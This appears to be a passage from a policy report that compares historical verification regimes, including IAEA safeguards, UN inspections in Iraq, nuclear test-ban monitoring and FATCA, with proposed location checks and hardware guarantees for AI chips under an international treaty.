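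Pressure continued after the terms changed. The G20 talked of penalties for tax havens that stayed out, and since 2017 the EU has kept a blacklist of jurisdictions it considers uncooperative. Some small states also send data without receiving any, because they have not met the confidentiality requirements or do not want the data. China and most other large economies adopted the OECD standard, though it still involved some coercion. Its main improvement on FATCA was that most participants receive data in return.

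### American nuclear safeguards and the IAEA

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States could supply reactors and enriched uranium to countries that signed a cooperation agreement. Turkey signed the first in June 1955, and Japan signed one in November. Buyers promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and American inspectors could visit to check. These checks, called safeguards, rest on accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it. Buyers had little bargaining power, because the United States was the main source of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. But a country that declined lost nothing it already had. The pressure was therefore milder than FATCA's, and more like a licence condition on AI chips than like the MATCH Act.

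In October 1956 a conference of 81 states approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened the following year with the power to apply safeguards. India's chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that the checks would fall only on countries that needed foreign help. The Soviet Union also resisted safeguards in the agency's early years. Even so, the American agreements often committed both sides to consult about handing the checks over to the IAEA.

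The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party agreement transferring inspections to the agency in September 1963. The United States suspended its own right to inspect for as long as the agency did the work. Other buyers signed similar agreements during the decade. The inspectors now worked for an international body, and a state could object to an individual inspector. They followed rules that the agency's members had approved in 1961 and revised in 1965. Their findings went to a board on which buyers, suppliers and the Soviet Union all had seats.

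The United States also accepted some of the checks it had pressed for. It placed four of its reactors under IAEA safeguards in 1962 and added the Yankee power station in Massachusetts in 1964. This was largely symbolic because it exposed no American weapons work, but it let the agency's inspectors practise on American soil.

In 1963 the Soviet Union changed its position and supported extending IAEA safeguards to large reactors. It had opposed the safeguards for much of the agency's first six years, despite having a seat on its board. By 1963 Moscow was worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, and its relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. The case suggests that a neutral operator is not enough to win a rival's trust, although the IAEA did give the Soviets a system they could support once they wanted one.

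The transfers had limits. In 1958 the United States allowed Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European states, to run its own safeguards on American material. Japan had to admit foreign inspectors while France and West Germany were checked by a body they belonged to, which caused resentment. The safeguards also covered only what a supplier had provided and the material that came from it, so a country could build another reactor without foreign help and leave it uninspected. Chip mechanisms that came only with American exports would leave the same gap. States did not accept checks on all their nuclear material until the agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

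### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq

Iraq had the least choice of any state in these cases. On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Trade sanctions would remain until it complied. The resolution also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which eventually had 21 members, to find the weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear material. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States supplied intelligence and flights by U-2 spy planes.

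UNSCOM's inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. But Iraq accused them of spying for Washington, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Washington Post reported in March that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, apparently without telling the commission's leaders. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned.

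In December 1999 Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members of the Security Council voted in favour, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The new inspectors were to be UN employees from as many countries as possible. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Iraqi oil revenue paid the inspectors' salaries, so UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, did not depend on staff lent by governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in exchange.

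Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out for nearly three years and admitted them in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade, so its consent is almost no evidence of trust. Other states' reactions are more informative. In early 2003 France, Russia and China cited UNMOVIC's reports when they argued for more inspections, although all three had abstained when the UN Security Council created it. But they opposed the war anyway, so they had an obvious reason to cite inspectors who had found no stockpiles.

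UNMOVIC continued to use American U-2 flights, alongside French Mirage aircraft, so the same American cameras that had served UNSCOM could contribute to an operator with independent staff. The United States and Britain discounted the inspectors' failure to find weapons and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The following year the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had held no significant stockpiles. A government that hands over a verification system may stop believing it when the new operator reaches unwelcome conclusions.

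### Did time or new terms bring states in?

The table compares how long the original arrangement had existed when a state with reason to distrust it accepted the newer one.

| Original arrangement | State and later arrangement | Time elapsed | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949 | Russia enters the Wassenaar talks, 1995 | 46 years | No named target; each state decides its own exports; every member can block a list change |
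| US nuclear safeguards, 1955 | Soviet Union supports IAEA safeguards, 1963 | 8 years | International inspectors; Soviet seat on the board; some US reactors included |
| FATCA, 2010 | China signs up to the OECD standard, 2015 | Under 6 years | Data goes to China as well as from it; no central collector |
| UNSCOM, 1991 | Iraq admits UNMOVIC, 2002 | 11 years | Inspectors employed by the UN; no intelligence given to governments; threat of invasion |

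Time did not have a consistent effect. CoCom lasted 45 years without winning over the states it targeted, and UNSCOM lost support the longer it worked. FATCA has been in force alongside the OECD standard for over a decade and remains an American system. Governments have kept complying, as one would expect from Hurd's point about motives, but their compliance doesn't make FATCA a neutral source of evidence for anyone else. No rival in any of these cases accepted findings from the original operator on the original terms.

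However, countries' interests usually changed at the same time as the terms. The Soviet Union had collapsed before Russia applied to join Wassenaar, and governments short of revenue after the 2008 financial crisis wanted bank data for themselves. These cases cannot separate the effect of a better operator from that of a rival's changed situation. The Soviet shift of 1963 suggests that a better operator may achieve little until the rival's interests change.

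Much of the technical content survived each change. CoCom's lists carried over into the transition to Wassenaar, the OECD reused FATCA's reporting model, and UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives. Distrust seems to have been directed mainly at the people in charge and how they used the system. For chip security, this is a reason to reuse a mechanism that allies adopted under pressure, provided that another operator can really take control of it. The consultation clauses in the nuclear agreements also suggest an easy precaution. An ally that passed a chip security rule now could authorise its government to hand the checks to an international body later, so that negotiators would not have to seek parliamentary approval again.

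### Rules that left no successor

All four cases are in the record because the rules had successors. Coerced rules that disappeared leave fewer documents and historians study them less, so a list of famous successors will overstate how often such rules turn into shared systems. Suppose 20 rules began under pressure, 15 lapsed, and 5 became international standards after a change of operator. Someone who studied only those 5 would conclude that changing the operator always worked, even if negotiators had also tried it with 10 of the rules that lapsed.

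The US pipeline ban of June 1982 lasted less than five months, and no other state adopted it, although the allies made some promises in connection with its removal. The American campaign for recoverable encryption in the 1990s is a closer parallel to chip security. The Clinton administration promoted a chip that would let officials with a warrant recover the keys to encrypted calls, and it urged other governments to adopt similar policies. The OECD's 1997 guidelines on cryptography did not recommend the approach, and the US government eventually gave it up, so a list of successful transfers would omit this case.

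Selection can also hide successes, because people may forget the pressure behind rules they now accept. In 2002 the US Congress told countries whose citizens could visit without visas to issue biometric passports or lose that privilege. More than 100 states now issue passports with chips, border officers in rival countries read them routinely, and few travellers remember the threat. Congress had left the technical standard to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and each state signs its passports with its own keys, so the pressure backed a standard that other governments had helped to write. This case also suggests that terms matter, but there may be other coerced rules that everyone now regards as normal even though their terms never changed.

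### How far each case is from chips

CoCom is the closest case by subject because it restricted technology that a rival wanted. But it did not produce findings about its members that others had to believe, and Wassenaar does not either. A chip location system would produce such findings constantly. Russia's membership in Wassenaar shows that a state may join an arrangement that requires little of it.

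Of these cases, FATCA works most like chip security rules. Private companies collect data because a powerful state threatens their business, and national authorities pass the data on. But the data concerns private taxpayers, so evidence of evasion does not implicate a government. The OECD could also manage without the United States because banks everywhere hold their own records. A chip security standard would be harder to run without US cooperation, since Nvidia and AMD control the firmware on most advanced chips. If Washington refused to let them share the keys, other states could not operate the mechanisms even if they adopted the same rules.

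The nuclear transfers are closest in purpose to the chip rules, since an international body took over a supplier's condition of sale and used it to check on governments. But an IAEA inspector could count fuel and examine a reactor's records without trusting the company that built it, whereas a location ping depends on software and keys inside the chip. A neutral body that took over inspections would still depend on that software and those keys unless it could also examine the chips.

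UNSCOM is a poor guide to how sovereign states would bargain over a treaty, because Iraq had just lost a war. But it is the best precedent for Beijing's fear that equipment like Nvidia's H20 chips, installed for one purpose, could secretly serve another. The camera relays in Iraq carried real inspection data and apparently also let American intelligence eavesdrop. UNMOVIC's new staffing rules could prevent inspectors from taking orders from Washington, but someone would still have had to open the equipment to find a hidden device.

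## Historical cases in which the verified parties negotiated the system

By the late 1960s, IAEA inspectors had taken over many of the checks that the United States had attached to its reactor sales. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, went much further by requiring every member except the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. The treaty left most of the inspection rules for later talks, so the states facing inspection could help write them. The inspected parties also helped design the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, a pair of American and Soviet test measurements in 1988, and a British-Norwegian device for checking warheads.

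### How West Germany and Japan limited the inspectors

The IAEA's board opened a Safeguards Committee to all member states in April 1970. Forty to fifty delegations usually attended, and after 82 sessions they had produced a model agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The board finished approving it in April 1971.

The inspected states had bargaining power. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalls in *Safeguards* (1971) that several countries with large nuclear industries had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until the inspection rules satisfied them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted those countries bound by the treaty, so they had reason to compromise. A Dutch government that held out against the MATCH Act would have less leverage, because American controls would reach ASML anyway.

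These countries worried mainly about their companies. According to an IAEA account, they feared that inspection might lead to industrial espionage. Ungerer lists the protections they obtained. Inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency had chosen together, where they could measure nuclear material without touring the rest of the plant. The agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed, had to keep commercial secrets, and could not send an inspector the state had refused.

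The agreement also capped routine inspection. In the formulas below, E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is larger, measured in a unit that gives more weight to material useful for weapons.

| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection a year, in inspector-days |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more |
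| Other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E |

A plant that separated 1,000 kg of plutonium a year would have its routine inspections capped at about 950 inspector-days, or three inspectors working all year. If its output quadrupled, the cap would only double. The agency could pool inspector-days across plants of the same type and ask for special inspections if routine ones left it unsure.

Under the agreement, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the agency checks them. Japan's Ryukichi Imai, writing alongside Ungerer, thought this would keep the agency from becoming "Big Brother". Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission stressed that the agency must also be able to verify the accounts independently. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by having Malaysia keep a register of the advanced chips on its territory and an international body check it. Under Huizenga's amendment,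 by contrast, the US Commerce Department could keep the record itself.

Imai also admitted that delegates had sometimes agreed to a text they understood differently. They left much of the interpretation to later technical arrangements, so the bargaining continued plant by plant.

The limits made inspections less effective. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) describes a system that concentrated on declared material and known plants, and so directed most of its effort at Canada, West Germany and Japan, which looked increasingly unlikely to build bombs. *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have caught any misuse in time. In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's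 members agreed an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Most of the companies that wanted protection from intrusive inspectors were honest, but the same rules also protected Iraq. If data-centre owners helped write the inspection rules for an AI treaty, other states would have to judge which limits only protected trade secrets and which would also help a cheater.

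### Why the United States and Britain offered their own plants

The NPT does not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections. West Germany and Japan objected that their nuclear industries would bear costs and risks that American and British competitors would avoid. According to the IAEA account, they insisted that the nuclear powers' civil plants be inspected too. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to inspection, except those with direct national security significance, and said he was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that the United States would refuse. Britain made a similar offer within days.

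The offers helped win over the other industrial states. Ungerer wrote in 1971 that inspection of civil material in the nuclear powers could dispel the remaining fears of discrimination "entirely". But the British agreement came into force only in 1978 and the American one in 1980. Each government chooses which plants to list and can remove them, and the agency inspects only a few. The agency has little reason to inspect more, since a country that openly has nuclear weapons reveals no secret by making material for them.

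If an AI treaty limited American chips as well as everyone else's, inspectors could find violations in American data centres, and China would have a practical reason to insist on access.

### Two nuclear tests that both sides measured

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check, and neither ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for 16 years. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the administration was misreading the evidence.

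The dispute was partly about rock. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion, Y, in kilotons, from the magnitude of its seismic waves, m:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

The value of *a* depends on the ground. It is about 4.45 for hard rock like that at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and roughly 0.35 lower at the American site in Nevada, where the ground below absorbs more of the waves. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada value would estimate it at about 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

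American officials preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the technicians use the returning pulses to measure how fast the cable shortens, then calculate the yield from that speed. The Soviet side favoured seismic measurement, which involved fewer foreigners at its test site.

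According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and decided to compare their measurement methods on real explosions. Each country would set off one bomb and let the other measure it on site. They carried out the Nevada test on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September.

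After the experiment, the two governments still disagreed about the best method. On the day of the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and that Moscow should now accept its "routine use" (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have analysed the results properly by then. In 1990 the two sides compromised on a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests and seismic monitoring from stations inside the other country. The treaty came into force that December, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test, so American scientists never used the protocol on a Soviet bomb.

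The joint tests let each side calibrate its instruments on an explosion it had watched, so neither had to accept the other's figure for *a*. A third state such as India also had more reason to believe a yield that American and Soviet scientists both accepted than one that only the Americans and the British agreed on. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial, each using their own servers to time replies from the same chips at sites both had visited.

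### A monitoring network that scientists designed before the treaty

On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a Group of Scientific Experts to consider how countries could jointly detect nuclear tests. Sweden had formally proposed the group that summer (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). According to Console's *The GSE Story*, its first task was to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data quickly, and centres to process it. Scientists from both Cold War blocs took part, although no test-ban treaty was in sight.

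The group ran three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. An experimental data centre in Arlington, Virginia, processed the data for the last trial. A new international centre in Vienna later took over its work and much of its software. NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, says that the Vienna centre also uses Norwegian methods every day. The signatories accepted American software under a new operator, in a system whose design their own scientists had tested for years.

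Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in 1994, with a mandate to take the scientists' work into account. At the end of the 1995 session, the 97-page draft had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. Governments still disagreed about what the treaty should ban, but the Acronym Institute reports that they had substantially agreed on the monitoring system, including where the stations would go.

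The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and most now operate. Some stations are seismic, some detect sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host countries run the stations and send the data to Vienna with digital signatures that reveal tampering. Any signatory can receive the raw data and the centre's analysis, even if it has not ratified the treaty. The centre reports where and when an event happened and how strong it was, but under the treaty, governments decide whether it was a nuclear explosion.

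This arrangement largely removes the problem in the earlier calculation, where Brazil suspected that an operator might make accusations regardless of the facts. The Vienna centre makes no accusations, and a government that doubts its analysis can redo it. Raw timing records from location pings would help Brazil less. Governments can check seismic data against their own seismometers, but only the chip can answer a ping.

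### How governments used the data on a North Korean test

North Korea set off its largest nuclear explosion on 3 September 2017 and announced within hours that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. More than 100 stations in the network detected it. The CTBT's organisation in Vienna shared its first estimates with member states the same day and raised the magnitude as analysts reviewed more data. Governments estimated the yield from these and their own measurements, and their published figures fit the formula with *a* at 4.45.

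| Magnitude | Yield by the formula, in kilotons | Official estimate, in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7, South Korean measurement | 46 | South Korea: 50 |
| 6.0, revised Vienna figure | 117 | Japan: 120 |
| 6.1, final Vienna figure | 158 | Japan: 160 |

Norwegian seismologists also estimated the magnitude at 6.1 but put the yield at about 250 kilotons, because they made different assumptions about the rock and the explosion's depth. These disagreements did no diplomatic damage, since no one needed an exact yield to conclude that North Korea had tested a bomb. On 11 September the UN Security Council unanimously tightened sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favour.

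This was an easy case. North Korea admitted the test, China had its own seismic stations near the border, and North Korea had never signed the treaty, so nobody had to rely on the treaty organization in Vienna to prove a violation. A much better test of the system would be a small, ambiguous explosion that a signatory denied. States would then need an on-site inspection, which they can't demand until the treaty is in force.

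The treaty may never take effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and the United States and China are among those that have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network runs anyway because the signatories set up a commission in November 1996 to build it, as NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes. An AI monitoring system could also start provisionally, although its work might then depend on yearly budgets.

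### A warhead detector that Britain and Norway built together

In 2007 scientists from Britain, which has nuclear warheads, and Norway, which does not, began studying how Norwegian inspectors might confirm that Britain was dismantling a warhead without learning how to make one. The NPT forbids Britain to help Norway make nuclear weapons, and an ordinary radiation detector would reveal too much. The scientists designed an information barrier, a box that measures gamma rays, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light.

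Britain would worry that such a box stored secret measurements, and Norway that someone had rigged it to show green. Designing it together let each side know every part. Building several identical boxes also helps, because the inspectors can choose some at random to take home and dismantle, and leave the rest for use.

Britain and Norway swapped roles in a 2009 exercise, with Norway playing the nuclear power, Britain the inspector, and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead. The box they built to verify warhead dismantlement is still at the research stage, and no treaty uses it. It could convince Britain and Norway, but a country that had no part in the design, such as Brazil, would have to examine a box itself or trust Norway's word. Some engineers have proposed designing chip security mechanisms jointly, and states outside the design team would face the same choice.

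### Iran and the IAEA since 2025

The shah's government accepted Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the 1971 model and has been in force since May 1974. The Islamic Republic inherited it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken the agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed them on 22 June.

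Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law a week later. Dawn's *Iranian lawmakers back suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025) reports that the speaker said the agency had put its credibility "up for auction" by refusing to condemn the attacks. Iran International reported that other lawmakers accused the agency of issuing false reports and helping foreign spies.

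*Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, by Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a London defence think tank, examines the charge that the IAEA is biased. She grants that the charge has some basis when it is made about the agency's board. The board consists of governments, the United States and three European countries proposed the resolution on Iran, and the vote was not unanimous. But the agency's technical staff wrote the report behind the resolution, and their concerns dated back through several directors general. The report also found no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme, which an agency trying to justify an attack would probably have left out. Dolzikova had previously raised the risk that member states might influence the staff.

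Iran has restored only a little access since then. In September 2025 its foreign minister and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the same day the agency's board demanded more information about its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June, says that inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power station but no other declared site. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency could no longer say how much remained or where it was, and it did not know the precise location of one declared enrichment plant. It was monitoring other sites through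 commercial satellite images.

On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Both can veto resolutions, so the council is unlikely to act.

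Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but still had no access elsewhere. The agency suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections in a report of 13 November and repeated that it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran, Russia and China replied at the November board meeting that full inspections would require an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026).

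Votes on the board partly follow alliances, so they are a poor measure of trust in the inspectors. Russia and China objected on legal grounds to the board's decision, and the three governments cited the Bushehr inspections as proof of Iran's cooperation, which suggests that they still see some value in the inspectors' work. Any AI treaty would face the same difficulty if a body of governments judged compliance. Keeping the technical staff separate would help third states believe the data, but it would not persuade an accused government to accept the verdict.

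Iran's other complaint would worry a treaty's negotiators more. President Masoud Pezeshkian asked what guarantee Iran had against further attacks even if it cooperated. Dolzikova warns that the strikes could convince other states that openness helps an enemy choose targets. An enemy could use a register of the world's largest AI data centres in the same way. That is another argument for coarse location checks, although the biggest sites are hard to hide from satellites.

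### How long each system took

| System | First talks | First use | Full legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards agreement | June 1970 | February 1972, in Finland | 1977 for West Germany and Japan |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1987 | August 1988 | December 1990, 16 years after the two countries signed the treaty |
| Test-ban network | July 1976 | February 2000, when the Vienna centre began regular provisional service | None yet |
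| British-Norwegian warhead detector | 2007 | 2009, in an exercise | None |

Negotiation was quickest where a deadline or a strong shared interest drove it. The NPT set a timetable for concluding safeguards agreements, and the committee could adapt an existing system. The test-ban scientists had neither a timetable nor a system to adapt, and spent 18 years on the design before governments began formal talks. Under FATCA, foreign banks first reported about five years after the American law passed. If a treaty on AI chips had to be ready within two or three years, negotiators would probably have to start from existing mechanisms, including any that allies had adopted under pressure.

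### What the inspected states gained

Negotiation gave governments ways to limit and check the operator. West Germany knew how many days inspectors could spend at its plants and could refuse an individual inspector. Soviet scientists measured an American bomb test with their own equipment, and Japan could use data from the test-ban organization in Vienna to make its own estimate of a North Korean explosion. FATCA gives foreign governments nothing comparable, since most cannot see what the American tax authority does with their banks' records. The negotiated systems required less trust from states, which may explain their acceptance better than any feeling of ownership does.

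The effect of joint work is hard to separate from the parties' interests. The Soviet Union agreed to the joint tests after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, came to power, and he might have accepted an American design too. The scientists' group is better evidence that joint work has some effect of its own, because it continued through the worst East–West tension of the early 1980s and ran its first large trial in 1984. Even so, governments did not sign a test ban until after the Cold War.

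Negotiation did not make the parties equal, and it could not protect Iran's plants from attack or make Iran let the inspectors back in. It also weakened inspection where the inspected states wanted secrecy, as Iraq's hidden programme showed.

The 1971 agreement adapted safeguards that had begun largely as suppliers' conditions of sale, so the line between negotiated systems and those that began under pressure is also less clear than the cases suggest. Chip security rules could develop the same way if states that had no part in writing them could reopen the terms. West Germany and Japan could do that because the NPT was worth much less without them. China would have similar leverage over an AI treaty, but Malaysia would probably need to bargain jointly with other chip buyers.

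## Technical analyses of whether a chip feature can be trusted whatever its origin

A location ping depends on software and keys inside the chip, so Brazil could fully accept a treaty and still doubt location data from an American-designed chip. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to reduce that doubt, which depend much more on who controls the chip than on how a government came to require the check.

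### One location report from chip to finding

Suppose a treaty body wants to know whether a particular Nvidia chip is still in a data centre in Brazil. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code that no other device should hold, and sends it back. The server checks the signature, times the reply and saves the result. Someone then compares the result with the chip's registered address and decides what to do if the reply was late or never came.

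In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give most of these jobs to American companies. The chip's maker would write the firmware, give each chip its key and set up the landmark servers. The US Commerce Department would periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start a check.

The table compares that system with an allied rule, in which an ally copies the American requirement but enforces it itself, and with the arrangements a treaty body could aim for.

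| Step | US-run rule | Allied rule | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia or AMD | Nvidia or AMD | Nvidia or AMD under joint review, or a joint design |
| Manufacture | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC, which Taiwan could supervise | The same factories, with observers from several states |
| Signing keys | Designer | Designer | Several states oversee their creation |
| Firmware updates | Designer signs them | Designer signs them | Several states must sign them |
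| Landmark servers | Designer | Ally or designer | Each party can run its own |
| Record of results | Commerce Department | Ally's licensing office, perhaps with a copy for Washington | International registry |
| Judgement on a failed check | Commerce Department | Ally's government, perhaps under American scrutiny | Member states, using a technical staff's report |

An allied rule would change little in the first four rows. Whether the Netherlands passed a chip security law after years of friendly talks or a week after an American ultimatum, the chips would run the same firmware with the same keys. Taiwan is a partial exception, because its officials could supervise TSMC's factories. Otherwise, an ally's independence could affect only the last three rows, where the ally could choose its own servers, keep its own records and reach its own decisions.

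A treaty could take over those last three steps fairly quickly. Sharing control of the keys and firmware would require the designer's cooperation and probably Washington's permission. Changes to the design or to factory oversight would help only with chips made afterward.

Third states may worry most about firmware updates, since an update can change the software a chip runs after it has passed every test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses this problem for hardware from an untrusted designer. The other parties would have to make sure that the keys were generated securely and that the designer did not abuse its usual authority to sign updates. To prevent that abuse, they would probably need a way to revoke the designer's key.

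A failed check is hard to interpret because a chip that does not respond may only be offline. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that many data centres are behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Avellar and Grunewald would treat an anomaly as a reason for a video inspection or a site visit.

A draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter about chips whose use inspectors can't verify. If the treaty body decided that its methods gave too little assurance about how the chips were used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off. Brazil would have to trust the body's judgement a great deal to accept that, because the body could shut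 down a Brazilian data centre without finding that Brazil had done anything wrong.

### A distance limit that any government can check

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, the speed that the IETF (2026), a body that writes internet standards, gives in a draft on location evidence. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip can be no more than half that distance away:

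200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its response time, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls.

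If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. But it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. Even a reply within one millisecond would only place the chip within 100 km of the server. That precision is enough for export officials, but a treaty that set a separate limit for each country would need inspections or some other method near borders.

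The distance bound doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Brazil could rent servers in several cities, time the replies and work out the distances itself. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. At that rate, ten servers would cost Brazil about $250,000 a year.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a cloud processor, using public measurement servers. The timings ruled out 9 of 11 decoy locations and were consistent with the true site. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong, and comparison with the others exposed the mistake. A treaty body that relied on a single operator's servers would have more difficulty noticing such errors.

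Independent timing would also protect Brazil against a false accusation. The earlier calculation of Brazil's beliefs assumed that it had only the operator's word. If the United States claimed that a chip had left Brazil, an Indian-run server in São Paulo could time the chip's next reply. A quick reply would show that the chip was nearby and refute the claim in front of other governments. The method is less useful for proving a violation, because a slow reply can have many innocent causes.

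A remote location check requires the data centre to let outside servers reach the chip, and the reply has to come from that chip and no other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting the private key the main security issue for these checks. A Brazilian engineer, for example, could confirm that a signature was valid, but not that there were no other copies of the key.

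In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If the method worked on millions of chips, a treaty body could record the fingerprints itself as chips left the factory rather than depend on the designer's keys.

### Why an export-control mechanism may be too weak for a treaty

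*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could verify much more about a chip than its location. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data passing between them. It could sign a statement, for example that training a model had taken less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If anyone interfered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys.

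States could also share control of the firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rules on the device could change only if certain key states, or a large majority of participants, signed the update. They also suggest that a device could stop working unless it installed updates regularly, such as every three months. That would keep security up to date, but states able to withhold their signatures could then stop other countries' chips. China objected to the possibility of remote shutdown when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, so it would probably accept such a device only if it had its own veto or a guarantee that existing rules would stay in force when the signatories disagreed.

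Petrie and colleagues imagine a path close to the one that allied chip security rules might follow. US export controls and commercial demand for security would produce the first systems. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, major governments would coordinate and extend those systems to many more data centres. Petrie and colleagues concede that the result would "not be entirely trustworthy", partly because no international body had watched the chips' production. They would still use it as a stopgap, in the hope that earlier testing had built enough confidence. Meanwhile, experts from the other side would review the design documents and source code, and laboratories would take sample components apart to see whether they matched the design.

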